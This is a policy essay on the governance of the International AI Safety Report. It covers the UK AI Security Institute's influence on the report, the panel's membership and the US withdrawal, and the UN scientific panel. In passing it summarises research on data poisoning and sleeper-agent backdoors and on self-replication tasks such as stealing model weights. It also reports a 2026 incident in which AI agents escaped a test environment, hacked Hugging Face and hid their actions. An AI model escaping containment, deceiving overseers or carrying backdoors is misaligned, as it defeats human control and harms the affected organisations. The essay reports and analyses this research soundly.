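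The experiment is clearly limited, because gibberish is a mild harm and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Other research in the report's list supports the general worry about hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed that such behaviour can survive safety training. But they did not test how many documents an attacker needs, so the figure of 250 rests on one study. Half of the sponsors' interest in it is also hard to separate from the host's.

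The institute also worked on a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Safeguards that developers add at the end of training are often easy to remove this way. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of dangerous material, and filtering did not appear to reduce their other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

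Another team, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), had argued in *Safety Pretraining* for building safety into a model from the start, and the report lists the two papers one after the other. The general approach therefore has independent support, but the result about biological weapons comes only from the institute and its partners.

The main example on loss of control is *RepliBench* (2025), in which Black, Stickland and colleagues at the institute tested whether AI models could copy themselves onto other computers and keep running. They divided this ability into 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as obtaining money, renting computers and stealing a model's files. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of five models had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up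 copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of copying itself yet, though they were improving fast.

This fits the 2026 report's conclusion that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are getting better at some of them. Google DeepMind's researchers reached a similar view in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), which included tests of whether a model could spread on its own. So the report doesn't depend on the institute for this conclusion either, although the other main source is a company testing its own models.

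Some of the institute's staff have published research that weakens the case for alarm. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which AI models secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They thought both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human motives into behaviour that might have simpler explanations. The report still cites the paper in its section on loss of control.

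### Scarce evidence or favour

The institute is one of the few organisations that can test a model before its developer releases it. If the report relied heavily on tests of unreleased models, it would have to cite the institute often, even if another organisation ran the secretariat.

This explanation is sound, but it fits the studies above less well than one might expect, because none of them obviously needed early access. The institute tested public models for its May 2024 results and for *RepliBench*, and the researchers who studied poisoned and filtered data trained small models of their own. The institute did have money, computing power and specialist staff. A university department would struggle to pay for an experiment with nearly 77,000 people, and many could not afford to train a series of models from scratch.

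Scarcity is therefore still part of the answer, although it is more a shortage of capacity to run large experiments than of access to secret models. This shortage also makes favouritism hard to detect, because if only one team has measured how many documents it takes to corrupt a model, the writers have to cite that team or leave the number out.

Favouritism towards the institute's research would be easier to see where the writers had a choice of sources. On persuasion, they had many studies to choose from and cited a wide range, including *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), in which Simon and Altay questioned the fear that AI was distorting elections. On research priorities, they cited the institute's agenda but also *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Bengio and dozens of others wrote after an international meeting. These choices don't look like attempts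 to promote the institute. A stronger test would be to look for good studies that contradicted the institute's and that the writers knew about but ignored. No critic seems to have published a list of such studies.

The secretariat's part in this is unclear. An official could have sent the writers a colleague's new paper, but most of these papers were public and well known in the field, and several people working on the report had written some of them.

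### Authors on both sides

No writer or senior adviser in any of the three editions lists the institute as an employer. The closest case is Paul Christiano. The contributors' page of the interim report, which AISI coordinated, states that he advised on the report before joining the American AI Safety Institute. The UK government included similar notes in the 2025 report for two advisers who had since moved to companies.

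Shared authorship is much more common than shared employment. At least six of the eight papers that institute staff helped to write have an author who also worked on the 2026 report:

- Bengio co-wrote a paper on monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning.
- Stephen Casper, a writer on all three editions, co-wrote the study of filtered training data.
- Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, also a writer on all three, co-wrote the study that found 250 documents were enough.
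- Sayash Kapoor, another writer, co-wrote a paper on how to design better tests for AI agents.
- Helen Margetts, a senior adviser, co-wrote the persuasion study.
- Kobi Hackenburg, who led the persuasion study and co-wrote the paper on scheming, was an informal reviewer of the report.

Experts on a narrow subject tend to know one another, so these overlaps are not sinister. A panel that excluded everyone who had worked with the institute would lose some of the best-qualified people. Kapoor is also hard to cast as the institute's ally, given his public doubts about AI catastrophe. But people naturally find their own research more convincing than strangers do. Mavroudis co-wrote the study on poisoned data, so having him on the writing team would have helped his colleagues to understand it and might have made them slower to criticise it.

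Hackenburg's case is a little different because he worked for the institute. The 2026 report lists him among more than 70 informal reviewers without giving their affiliations, although it gives the employers of its writers and advisers and lists civil society and industry reviewers by organisation. A reader would have to look him up to learn that someone from the host agency had commented on a report that cites his work. The interim report was more open about this, since it named the institute as a source of comments.

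The 2024 rules require contributors to declare their interests, but none of the three editions lists a section for declarations in its table of contents, and the contributor pages give little beyond job titles and employers. The secretariat may hold declarations privately, which would satisfy a rule that people must declare interests to the Chair or to officials. Private declarations would not help a minister in another country find out whether a section's writers are assessing their own research. Scientific journals usually print such statements at the end of an article, and a page or two would be enough in the report.

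The asterisks have a similar gap, since they mark company research but not research by the institute or any other government body. Readers can identify works the institute published because its name is in the reference, but papers its staff co-wrote look like any other academic work. The poisoning study has no asterisk either, although Anthropic took part, because company researchers were less than half of its authors. Bengio and colleagues, who already accept that readers should know who paid for the evidence, could fix much of this by adding a second symbol for work involving the institute.

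### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, less than seven weeks before the 2026 International AI Safety Report came out, the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems were changing. It draws on two years of testing and covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and AI's influence on people. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has sections on all of these.

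The institute could present its results directly in the Trends Report. Its staff reported that models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks they were given, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Staff had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but this was getting harder. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

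These numbers are useful and partly encouraging. But the institute chose the tasks, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and no international panel had to comment on the draft. Bengio's writers are supposed to compare such results with other people's and explain where experts disagree. The Trends Report is not among the first 818 references in the 2026 report, and it probably appeared too late for the writers to make much use of it.

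The factsheet also openly states the government's aims for the publication, which were to build trust, inform policy and "highlight the world‑leading technical work" of the institute. The government also planned to use it to guide its work with AI developers and to help keep Britain ahead of fast-changing risks. Bengio could hardly include such aims in an international report, and the British government no longer needs him to because it has its own publication.

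The institute can publish its findings under its own name whenever it likes, so it has less reason to risk a scandal by slipping them into the international report. It still has some motive to do so, because the international report offers the apparent agreement of experts from some 30 countries, which the Trends Report cannot. A finding that appears in both will carry more weight abroad than one that only the British government has endorsed.

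The AI Security Institute also reaches other governments more directly. It says its test results feed into "day‑to‑day engagement" with companies, national security partners and international counterparts. A foreign official may therefore have heard about the same study from the institute's staff, read about it in the Trends Report and seen it again in the international report. If that official's government then adopts a policy that matches the institute's views, it will be very hard to tell which of the three influenced the decision.

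## Which governments backed the report, and the absence of the United States in 2026

In February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the new edition as "backed by" the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments commit themselves to much less than this phrase implies. The difference matters because officials are more likely to trust the report if their own government stands behind it.

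### What a government does when it backs the report

A government backs the report by nominating someone to the panel. The nominee reads drafts, sends comments and attends a few meetings. The UK government's 2024 rules include no step for governments to approve the report. Bengio and colleagues write that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Nominating someone therefore does not commit a country to any action on AI or mean that it has formally agreed with the findings.

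The nominees commented on drafts written by others, but people promoting the report have sometimes claimed that they did more. When the UK government announced the panel in February 2024, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". The UK government's page for the 2025 report counted the nominees among the 100 experts who had written it.

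The disclaimers are more careful, but they have loosened slightly. The 2025 report states that it "does not represent" the views of any government that supported it. The 2026 report changed this to "does not necessarily represent", which allows that some of them may agree with it.

Many nominees do not work for the government that chose them. On the UK government's list of July 2025, Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser and France's was its national coordinator for AI, but Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Mexico chose the managing director of the company LobsterTel. Kitano was already on the panel for the interim report, although Bengio kept companies out of that review to avoid conflicts of interest. Kitano's comments are weak evidence of what the Japanese government thinks of AI risk.

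### The panel from 2024 to 2026

| | February 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 30 | 30, two without a nominee | 29 |
| Organisations | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| United States | Saif Khan, Commerce Department | Saif Khan, Commerce Department | Abby Warren, Commerce Department | Absent |
| China | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng | Present |

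In two years, only the OECD joined and only the United States left. The nominees were also fairly stable, at least at first. Of the 33 in the UK government's 2025 report, 27 were still on the list that July.

The panel has not grown beyond the governments that Britain invited to Bletchley Park in 2023. Its only African members are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and its only Latin American members are Brazil, Chile and Mexico. South Africa and Argentina have no seat. Under the 2024 rules, the membership should be reconsidered after every summit, but no new country joined between the first list and the 2026 report, a period that included two summits.

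Australia and the Philippines had no nominee in July 2025, but both had one again by February. On its page *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Australia's industry department names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as the country's panel member. The secretariat's duties include forming the panel, so its staff probably helped fill these gaps. They or their colleagues also made an error in the July list, which gives South Korea's nominee the same job title as Nigeria's, word for word. Earlier lists describe the South Korean nominee as a professor at Seoul National University.

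A reader of the 2026 report could easily miss that a country had left. The 2025 report credited "30 countries" and then named the three organisations. The 2026 report refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but the combined figure makes the drop from 30 countries hard to see. Bengio's web page, also called *International AI Safety Report 2026*, puts the number of countries at 29. The report lists the countries alphabetically without mentioning that one is missing, and the nominees' names are on a website rather than in the report.

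### The American departure

The first American nominee, Saif Khan, advised the commerce secretary on critical and emerging technologies, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. By July 2025 Abby Warren, a lawyer in the Commerce Department, had replaced him. The United States therefore still had a seat almost six months into Donald Trump's second term and nearly five months after it refused to sign the Paris declaration.

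Bengio confirmed the American absence in an interview when the 2026 report came out. He said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He did not give a reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

"Sign" is an odd word here, since the published rules don't ask anyone to sign anything. The United States seems to have withheld its name. It could not withdraw the comments it had already sent, and the writers may have acted on some of them, so American officials may have influenced a report that doesn't list their country. China is listed, but nobody outside the process can tell whether it influenced the text.

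The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have wanted nothing to do with an international report on AI safety. The second explanation fits the surrounding events better. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in September 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it opposed all multilateral initiatives to govern AI. Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke that month at AI Safety Connect, an event held during the UN General Assembly, although people from China's and Canada's AI safety institutes did. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

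Ireland recorded its complaints about the interim report in a note at the back and stayed on the panel. If the United States objected to particular passages, it could have asked to do the same, unless that right had lapsed by 2026.

The United States may still have objected to the report's content. An administration that worries about overregulation might well dislike a report whose summary describes growing real-world evidence for several risks. Trump's views have not obviously softened since. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), an opinion article for Semafor, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of other leaders, including Xi Jinping.

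Bengio reacted mildly in public, saying that when it came to understanding AI, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The loss of expertise was limited because American researchers and companies stayed involved. At least nine of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 report work at American institutions, and OpenAI reviewed the report, which it had not done in 2025. China's government, by contrast, stayed on the panel, but the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had reviewed the 2025 report, is not on the 2026 list of reviewers.

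The loss of authority is more serious. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government has the most power over them. A minister from another country who wants to raise the report's findings with Washington can no longer point out that an American official helped to review them. The United States also no longer has a panel member to promote the findings at home.

India's involvement partly made up for this in public. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword, but South Korea and France had also supplied one before hosting their summits, so the foreword alone shows little special commitment. Vaishnaw went beyond courtesy by singling out "if-then" commitments as a practical way to reduce severe failures, although the report itself endorses no policy tools. Under these commitments, a developer promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level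 of ability.

### How much the British host had to do with it

For a team of 14 people, the UK secretariat has a respectable record of keeping countries on the panel. Almost all of them stayed, even though Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration and its minister called in Munich for democracies to lead in AI. All 24 panel countries that had signed the declaration, including China, were still on the panel a year later, as was Saudi Arabia, which had not signed.

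But staying requires little of a government, which only has to leave its nominee in place. In return, it sees drafts early and can try to correct what it dislikes. China would have had good reason to keep its seat even if it thought poorly of the host. The secretariat would deserve more credit if its staff had persuaded a wavering government to stay, but such conversations rarely become public.

Critics can answer that a report so closely tied to one country is easy for others to leave. Some readers see it as British. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), a Princeton University article about the university's own contributors, called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report". The panel is based on a summit invitation rather than a treaty, so the United States could leave without giving notice or an explanation.

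This explains how quietly the United States left better than it explains why. The United States also left the World Health Organization, which belongs to its member states, is founded on a treaty and requires a year's notice from the United States. It was hostile to AI initiatives at the UN too, so moving the secretariat there would probably not have kept it on the panel. The American name came off the report even though Britain, the secretariat's host, had sided with the United States in Paris and then made its own institute sound more like a security agency.

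Britain probably played only a small part in the US departure. The other 29 countries stayed more because membership demanded little of them than because of the secretariat's skill, and those light demands also made it easy for the United States to leave. A UN secretariat would have had a better chance of widening the panel, which is still limited to the countries Britain invited to its 2023 summit.

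### What governments have done with the report

A government can back the report without reading it, and one that does read it can circulate or cite it without changing its views.

Britain has circulated the report most visibly. When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, sent the 2025 report to a Commons committee, he also promised to place it in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. He predicted that it would become "an important resource for policymakers worldwide". He later cited it in a speech in Munich to support the institute's work, which had begun before the report existed.

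Bengio timed the editions for the summits, so these are an obvious place to look for the report's influence on several governments at once. The Paris declaration of February 2025 did not mention the report, though delegates may have read it before negotiating.

Australia's use of the report is more interesting because Australia had no part in running the process. On its page about the report, the industry department summarises the 2026 findings and stresses that the report makes no policy recommendations. The department then adds a recommendation of its own, that uncertainty about AI's future "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. Most people would agree with it, but it shows how a government can turn a neutral report into an argument for action by summarising it. The page does not connect the findings to any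 Australian law or programme, so it is evidence that the department promoted the report, but not that the findings changed a decision.

The safety report's ideas may also have spread without a citation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel argued that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act. This closely resembles the safety report's "evidence dilemma". The most likely link is Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, so the resemblance doesn't show that any government had taken up the idea.

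Britain is a useful test of whether backing the report leads to legislation, because its government has hosted the secretariat for three years and is closer to the report than any other. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not introduced them by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used the power. The report does not recommend legislation, so the lack of it does not mean the report has failed, but hosting the secretariat was not enough to make ministers keep their promise.

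Governments seem to have acted faster in response to events. During the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rough describes the government's plan for a team to respond to AI agent incidents as a reaction to episodes like this. The 2026 report had warned five months earlier that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed in testing, and officials who had read it may have understood the incident more quickly, but the incident is a simpler explanation for the new team than the report is.

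The same problem arises with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of any duty to report incidents. The International AI Safety Report also covers testing and incident tracking, so it could have influenced the committee's findings. But the committee's summary cites recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, and MPs could also draw on their own witnesses and the institute's expertise.

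The committee has also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which it wants Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Negotiations over such a convention would produce successive drafts and briefing papers. If a government changed its position after its officials read the safety report, those documents would be better evidence of the change than the speeches.

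## The United Nations panel and the search for a permanent host

In January 2025 Britain promised to keep the secretariat only until governments agreed on a long-term home for the report, and by early December 2026 they had not announced one. The United Nations, the most obvious candidate, had meanwhile set up its own scientific panel, with Bengio as one of its two chairs.

### The hosts people suggested

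The talks that the UK government expected to inform the choice pointed to two possible hosts. One was the UN, whose members had in 2024 adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The other was the Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of national bodies that has since changed its name.

As host, the UN could have opened the report to more countries, but it had no scientific panel on AI then. The network could have spread the secretariat over several countries, as the IPCC does with its support units. But its other members would have shared the British institute's conflict of interest, because institutes that test AI models also produce evidence that the report has to assess.

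Pouget and colleagues had argued in their August 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper that no single body could do the whole job. They proposed that the UN run a broad assessment with close involvement from its member states, while independent scientists kept writing a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended a small core staff who would stay on from one summit to the next and work with a team from each host country. Past, present and future hosts would coordinate, and the staff would keep in regular touch with the UN and the network. The memo came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in the same month as the British promise. Its 30 authors included Bengio and Henry de Zoete, later a director of the institute, though according to the memo they did not all agree with every recommendation.

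Velasco and colleagues were writing about the summits and counted the safety report among the summits' achievements. A permanent summit staff could still have hosted the report. But the memo proposed reserving the summits' main track for the leading companies and a core group of countries chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities. A report produced under that arrangement might have been well informed, but countries outside the group would have had little reason to regard it as theirs.

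No government seems to have publicly proposed a specific host since then.

### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats, according to Euronews (2026). Several UN bodies and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres drew up a shortlist, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

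The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from African countries, whereas the safety report's advisory panel has three African seats. The British member, Sonia Livingstone, studies children's lives online. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The United States opposed the panel as "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", Euronews reported. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the vote on its members. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), reports that Ukraine's delegate alleged that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

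Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Britain's delegate called trust in the panel's independence, rigour and diversity of views "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy". Other governments could fairly hold the report that Britain hosts to the same standard.

The resolution left the panel to write its own rules. Oweke, the former UN negotiator, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, but richer countries refused any channel for political influence. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore decide how the panel handles drafts, disagreements and conflicts of interest.

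### A report in July and a brief in September

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new forum for discussing AI policy. According to the UN transcript of the launch briefing, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it.

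In Bengio's safety report, by contrast, he can keep a contested claim if he finds the evidence good enough. The UN panel's members negotiated towards what they could all accept, though none had to endorse every sentence. They still warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Because the warning survived negotiation, it probably has wide support among the members, but readers cannot see which claims they removed to reach agreement.

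The panel also covers the benefits of AI, which the safety report mostly leaves aside. The United Nations report describes AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and tools in local languages that help health workers in poor areas. It also devotes several sections to the divide between countries, a topic Bengio had cut from the 2026 edition of the safety report. Ressa told reporters that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

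The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. After the July report, Brookings listed three coming subjects: the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. The first brief, published on 21 September, instead examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarised the brief in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel did not predict a severe case,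 but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of incident and its analysis. They saw the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight, for which liability law already offers a remedy. They also thought the panel attributed motives to software despite saying it was not doing so, for example where it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

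The point about motives is good, because a government that thinks of the agents as plotting may pay less attention to the company that gave them access. The complaint about company failings is weaker, since the panel put neglected cybersecurity first and discussed liability, though it thought causation and very large losses would be hard to deal with in law. The choice of incident is easy to explain, since the briefs exist to cover new developments and this was the biggest of the summer. But the panel's first brief was therefore on loss of control, which the safety report already covered, and the panel left the environment, which the safety report had dropped, for later.

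### The two assessments compared

The table draws on the panel's own description of its work and on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit, with no fixed end | From the General Assembly, for three years |
| Selection of experts | The Chair appoints the writers; 29 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General shortlists and the General Assembly appoints 40 members, who are the authors |
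| Secretariat | Nine people from the institute and five from Mila | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Speed | Yearly, with two Key Updates in late 2025 | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |
| Government control | Nominees comment on drafts; the Chair has the final say | Governments appoint the members; the UN does not review or approve the findings |

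Governments get involved in the two reports at different stages. They chose the UN report's writers. They have no say over who writes the safety report, but their nominees see the drafts. In July, Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments would be able to filter the UN panel's findings, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. In September the panel said that its findings need no UN approval, which partly answers that question.

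The UN took almost six months to choose the members of its panel, but the panel then worked about as fast as the British-hosted process had at the start. The UN members published a preliminary report about 20 weeks after their appointment, and the interim safety report came out about 15 weeks after the British government announced its advisory panel. The usual argument that only a small, informal process can keep up with AI is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, although Oweke points out that the UN's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

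The UN's staff are also closer to the content than governments intended. Governments had not wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to control the secretariat. Oweke attributes their caution to rivalry among UN agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Yet that office now coordinates the secretariat, under Amandeep Singh Gill, who had sat on the safety report's advisory panel. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the staff provide logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel".

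Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the panel's scientists and this office because the office has its own policy mandate. Critics of the British arrangement could make nearly the same argument about the institute. If the safety report moved to the UN, its host would still have an agenda, but would at least answer to 193 governments.

### One assessment or two

The first argument for a single assessment is that the two reports overlap. Participants in a private discussion that Brookings convened in July 2026 also noticed this. Each report needs specialists, reviewers and a staff, and a small government may have only one official to read both.

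That official might also take agreement between the reports as confirmation, when it is partly repetition. The United Nations report cites the first Key Update, which Bengio chaired and the British institute helped to produce. It also cites the institute's large persuasion experiment, by Hackenburg and colleagues, although the institute has no part in the UN's secretariat. That citation counts slightly in favour of the London secretariat, because if a separate group of 40 experts also found the study worth citing, the safety report's writers probably did not need an official to press it on them.

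However, a single UN assessment would have to cover many subjects. The preliminary report covers seven fields, from farming to democracy, in fewer than 50 pages before its references. The 2026 safety report spends about as many pages on individual risks alone. A regulator who wants to know how well a particular safeguard works needs that level of detail.

The UN panel may not last, either. It has a three-year remit, and the Global Dialogue it informs has authority to meet only once more, in May 2027. If governments closed the safety report now and then let the panel lapse in 2029, they would have no regular international assessment of AI risk. People at the Brookings discussion also said that the change of leadership at the UN makes it less certain what comes next.

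Some lawmakers appear to have used the safety report already. According to Brookings, California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on it and on the state's own study of frontier AI. A speaker at the discussion also said that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. These are some of the best public signs that the report has affected what governments do. However, the speaker was anonymous, and the categories are broad enough for a drafter to have found them elsewhere.

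Producing two assessments seems worth the effort while the UN panel is new. They would be more useful if the safety report kept to technical detail about advanced AI and the UN used its wider membership to cover the subjects Bengio cut.

### Bengio's two roles

Bengio should make such a division easier, because he knows both timetables and both sets of drafts and can see when two teams are about to review the same studies. There is little sign of a division so far, and the UN panel's first brief was about the risk that has worried him most for years.

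He has less power at the UN. He shares the chair with Ressa, whose main concern is the effect of false information on democracy, and he needs the broad agreement of 38 other members. If they had thought his fears exaggerated, they could have said so or refused the passages on catastrophe. Ressa told reporters that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence "and arrived at the same place". That may corroborate the safety report. But he had already led three assessments (two full editions and an interim one), so he brought a structure, a vocabulary and a reading list, which colleagues with six weeks to write may have welcomed.

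Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the UN report's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argued that earlier definitions by the OECD and the EU had better acknowledged the role of the people who design and train the systems. Bengio sounded closer to Salvaggio's view at the launch, where he said that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives" and could choose to develop it differently.

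Bengio also takes part in policy debates in his own name and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, according to the *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A reporter at the launch asked him whether a panel that makes no recommendations would repeat the early history of the IPCC, which described climate change for years while little happened. He replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. He said scientists who want to argue for policies can do so outside the panel, as he and Ressa do.

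That is a sensible rule, but it relies on the audience noticing which role he is speaking in. Two international reports and a good deal of advocacy now depend on his reputation. If he made a serious mistake, or governments lost confidence in him, both reports would suffer.

### Donors and the Byline Times investigation

The UN panel's money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on a technology fortune. In July Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had not published how much each funder gave, any conditions on the money, or its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The critics also have connections to disclose. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the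 website that published their criticism has received Omidyar money.

On 25 September, four days after the brief about OpenAI's agents, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). Its investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose technology the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

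A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but it does not show that money changed a finding. The panel's September brief was not flattering to OpenAI, though a donor might have its own reasons for wanting the public to worry about powerful AI. Disclosure is a fairly well-known remedy in other fields. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings.

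Ahmed's allegation is about the UN panel and its donors. It is not evidence against the safety report's British secretariat, whose officials work for a government, even though Bengio is part of both bodies. However, the safety report shares the weakness that made the story possible, because it has no published declarations from its writers either.

### The position in December 2026

In February the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report still said the secretariat was in the institute, and nobody seems to have announced a change since. Nobody seems to have announced a third edition either, or who would chair it or provide its staff. The British promise therefore still stands, almost two years after ministers made it.

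Other governments cannot tell from the public record whether anyone is planning another edition. The series may still continue, since planning for the last edition began a year before it came out.

Two British documents from November 2026 did not settle the question of a permanent host. The first is a four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the prime minister, dated 29 November. Downing Street published it the next day with a notice that mentions neither the International AI Safety Report nor its secretariat. The summary of the second, *Guardrails for growth*, from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute as an "internationally recognised centre of expertise" in testing and research but does not mention the secretariat.

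The committee wants Britain to pursue a convention on AI safety in 2027. The convention could eventually provide another host for the report, since treaties often have a secretariat and need scientific advice, though the committee does not suggest this in its summary. In the meantime, a government that hopes to lead the negotiations would have a reason to keep hosting the report.

The next AI summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, after a series of preparatory events. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity and the responsible, safe use of AI. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the summit. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which belongs to many countries. The announcement does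 not mention the International AI Safety Report.

Every edition has come out within a few weeks of a summit. A third on the same pattern would be due around the start of June 2027, about 16 months after the last. The UN panel's next annual report is meant for the Global Dialogue in New York in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. If Bengio stays in both posts, he will have to finish two international assessments within about a month of each other.
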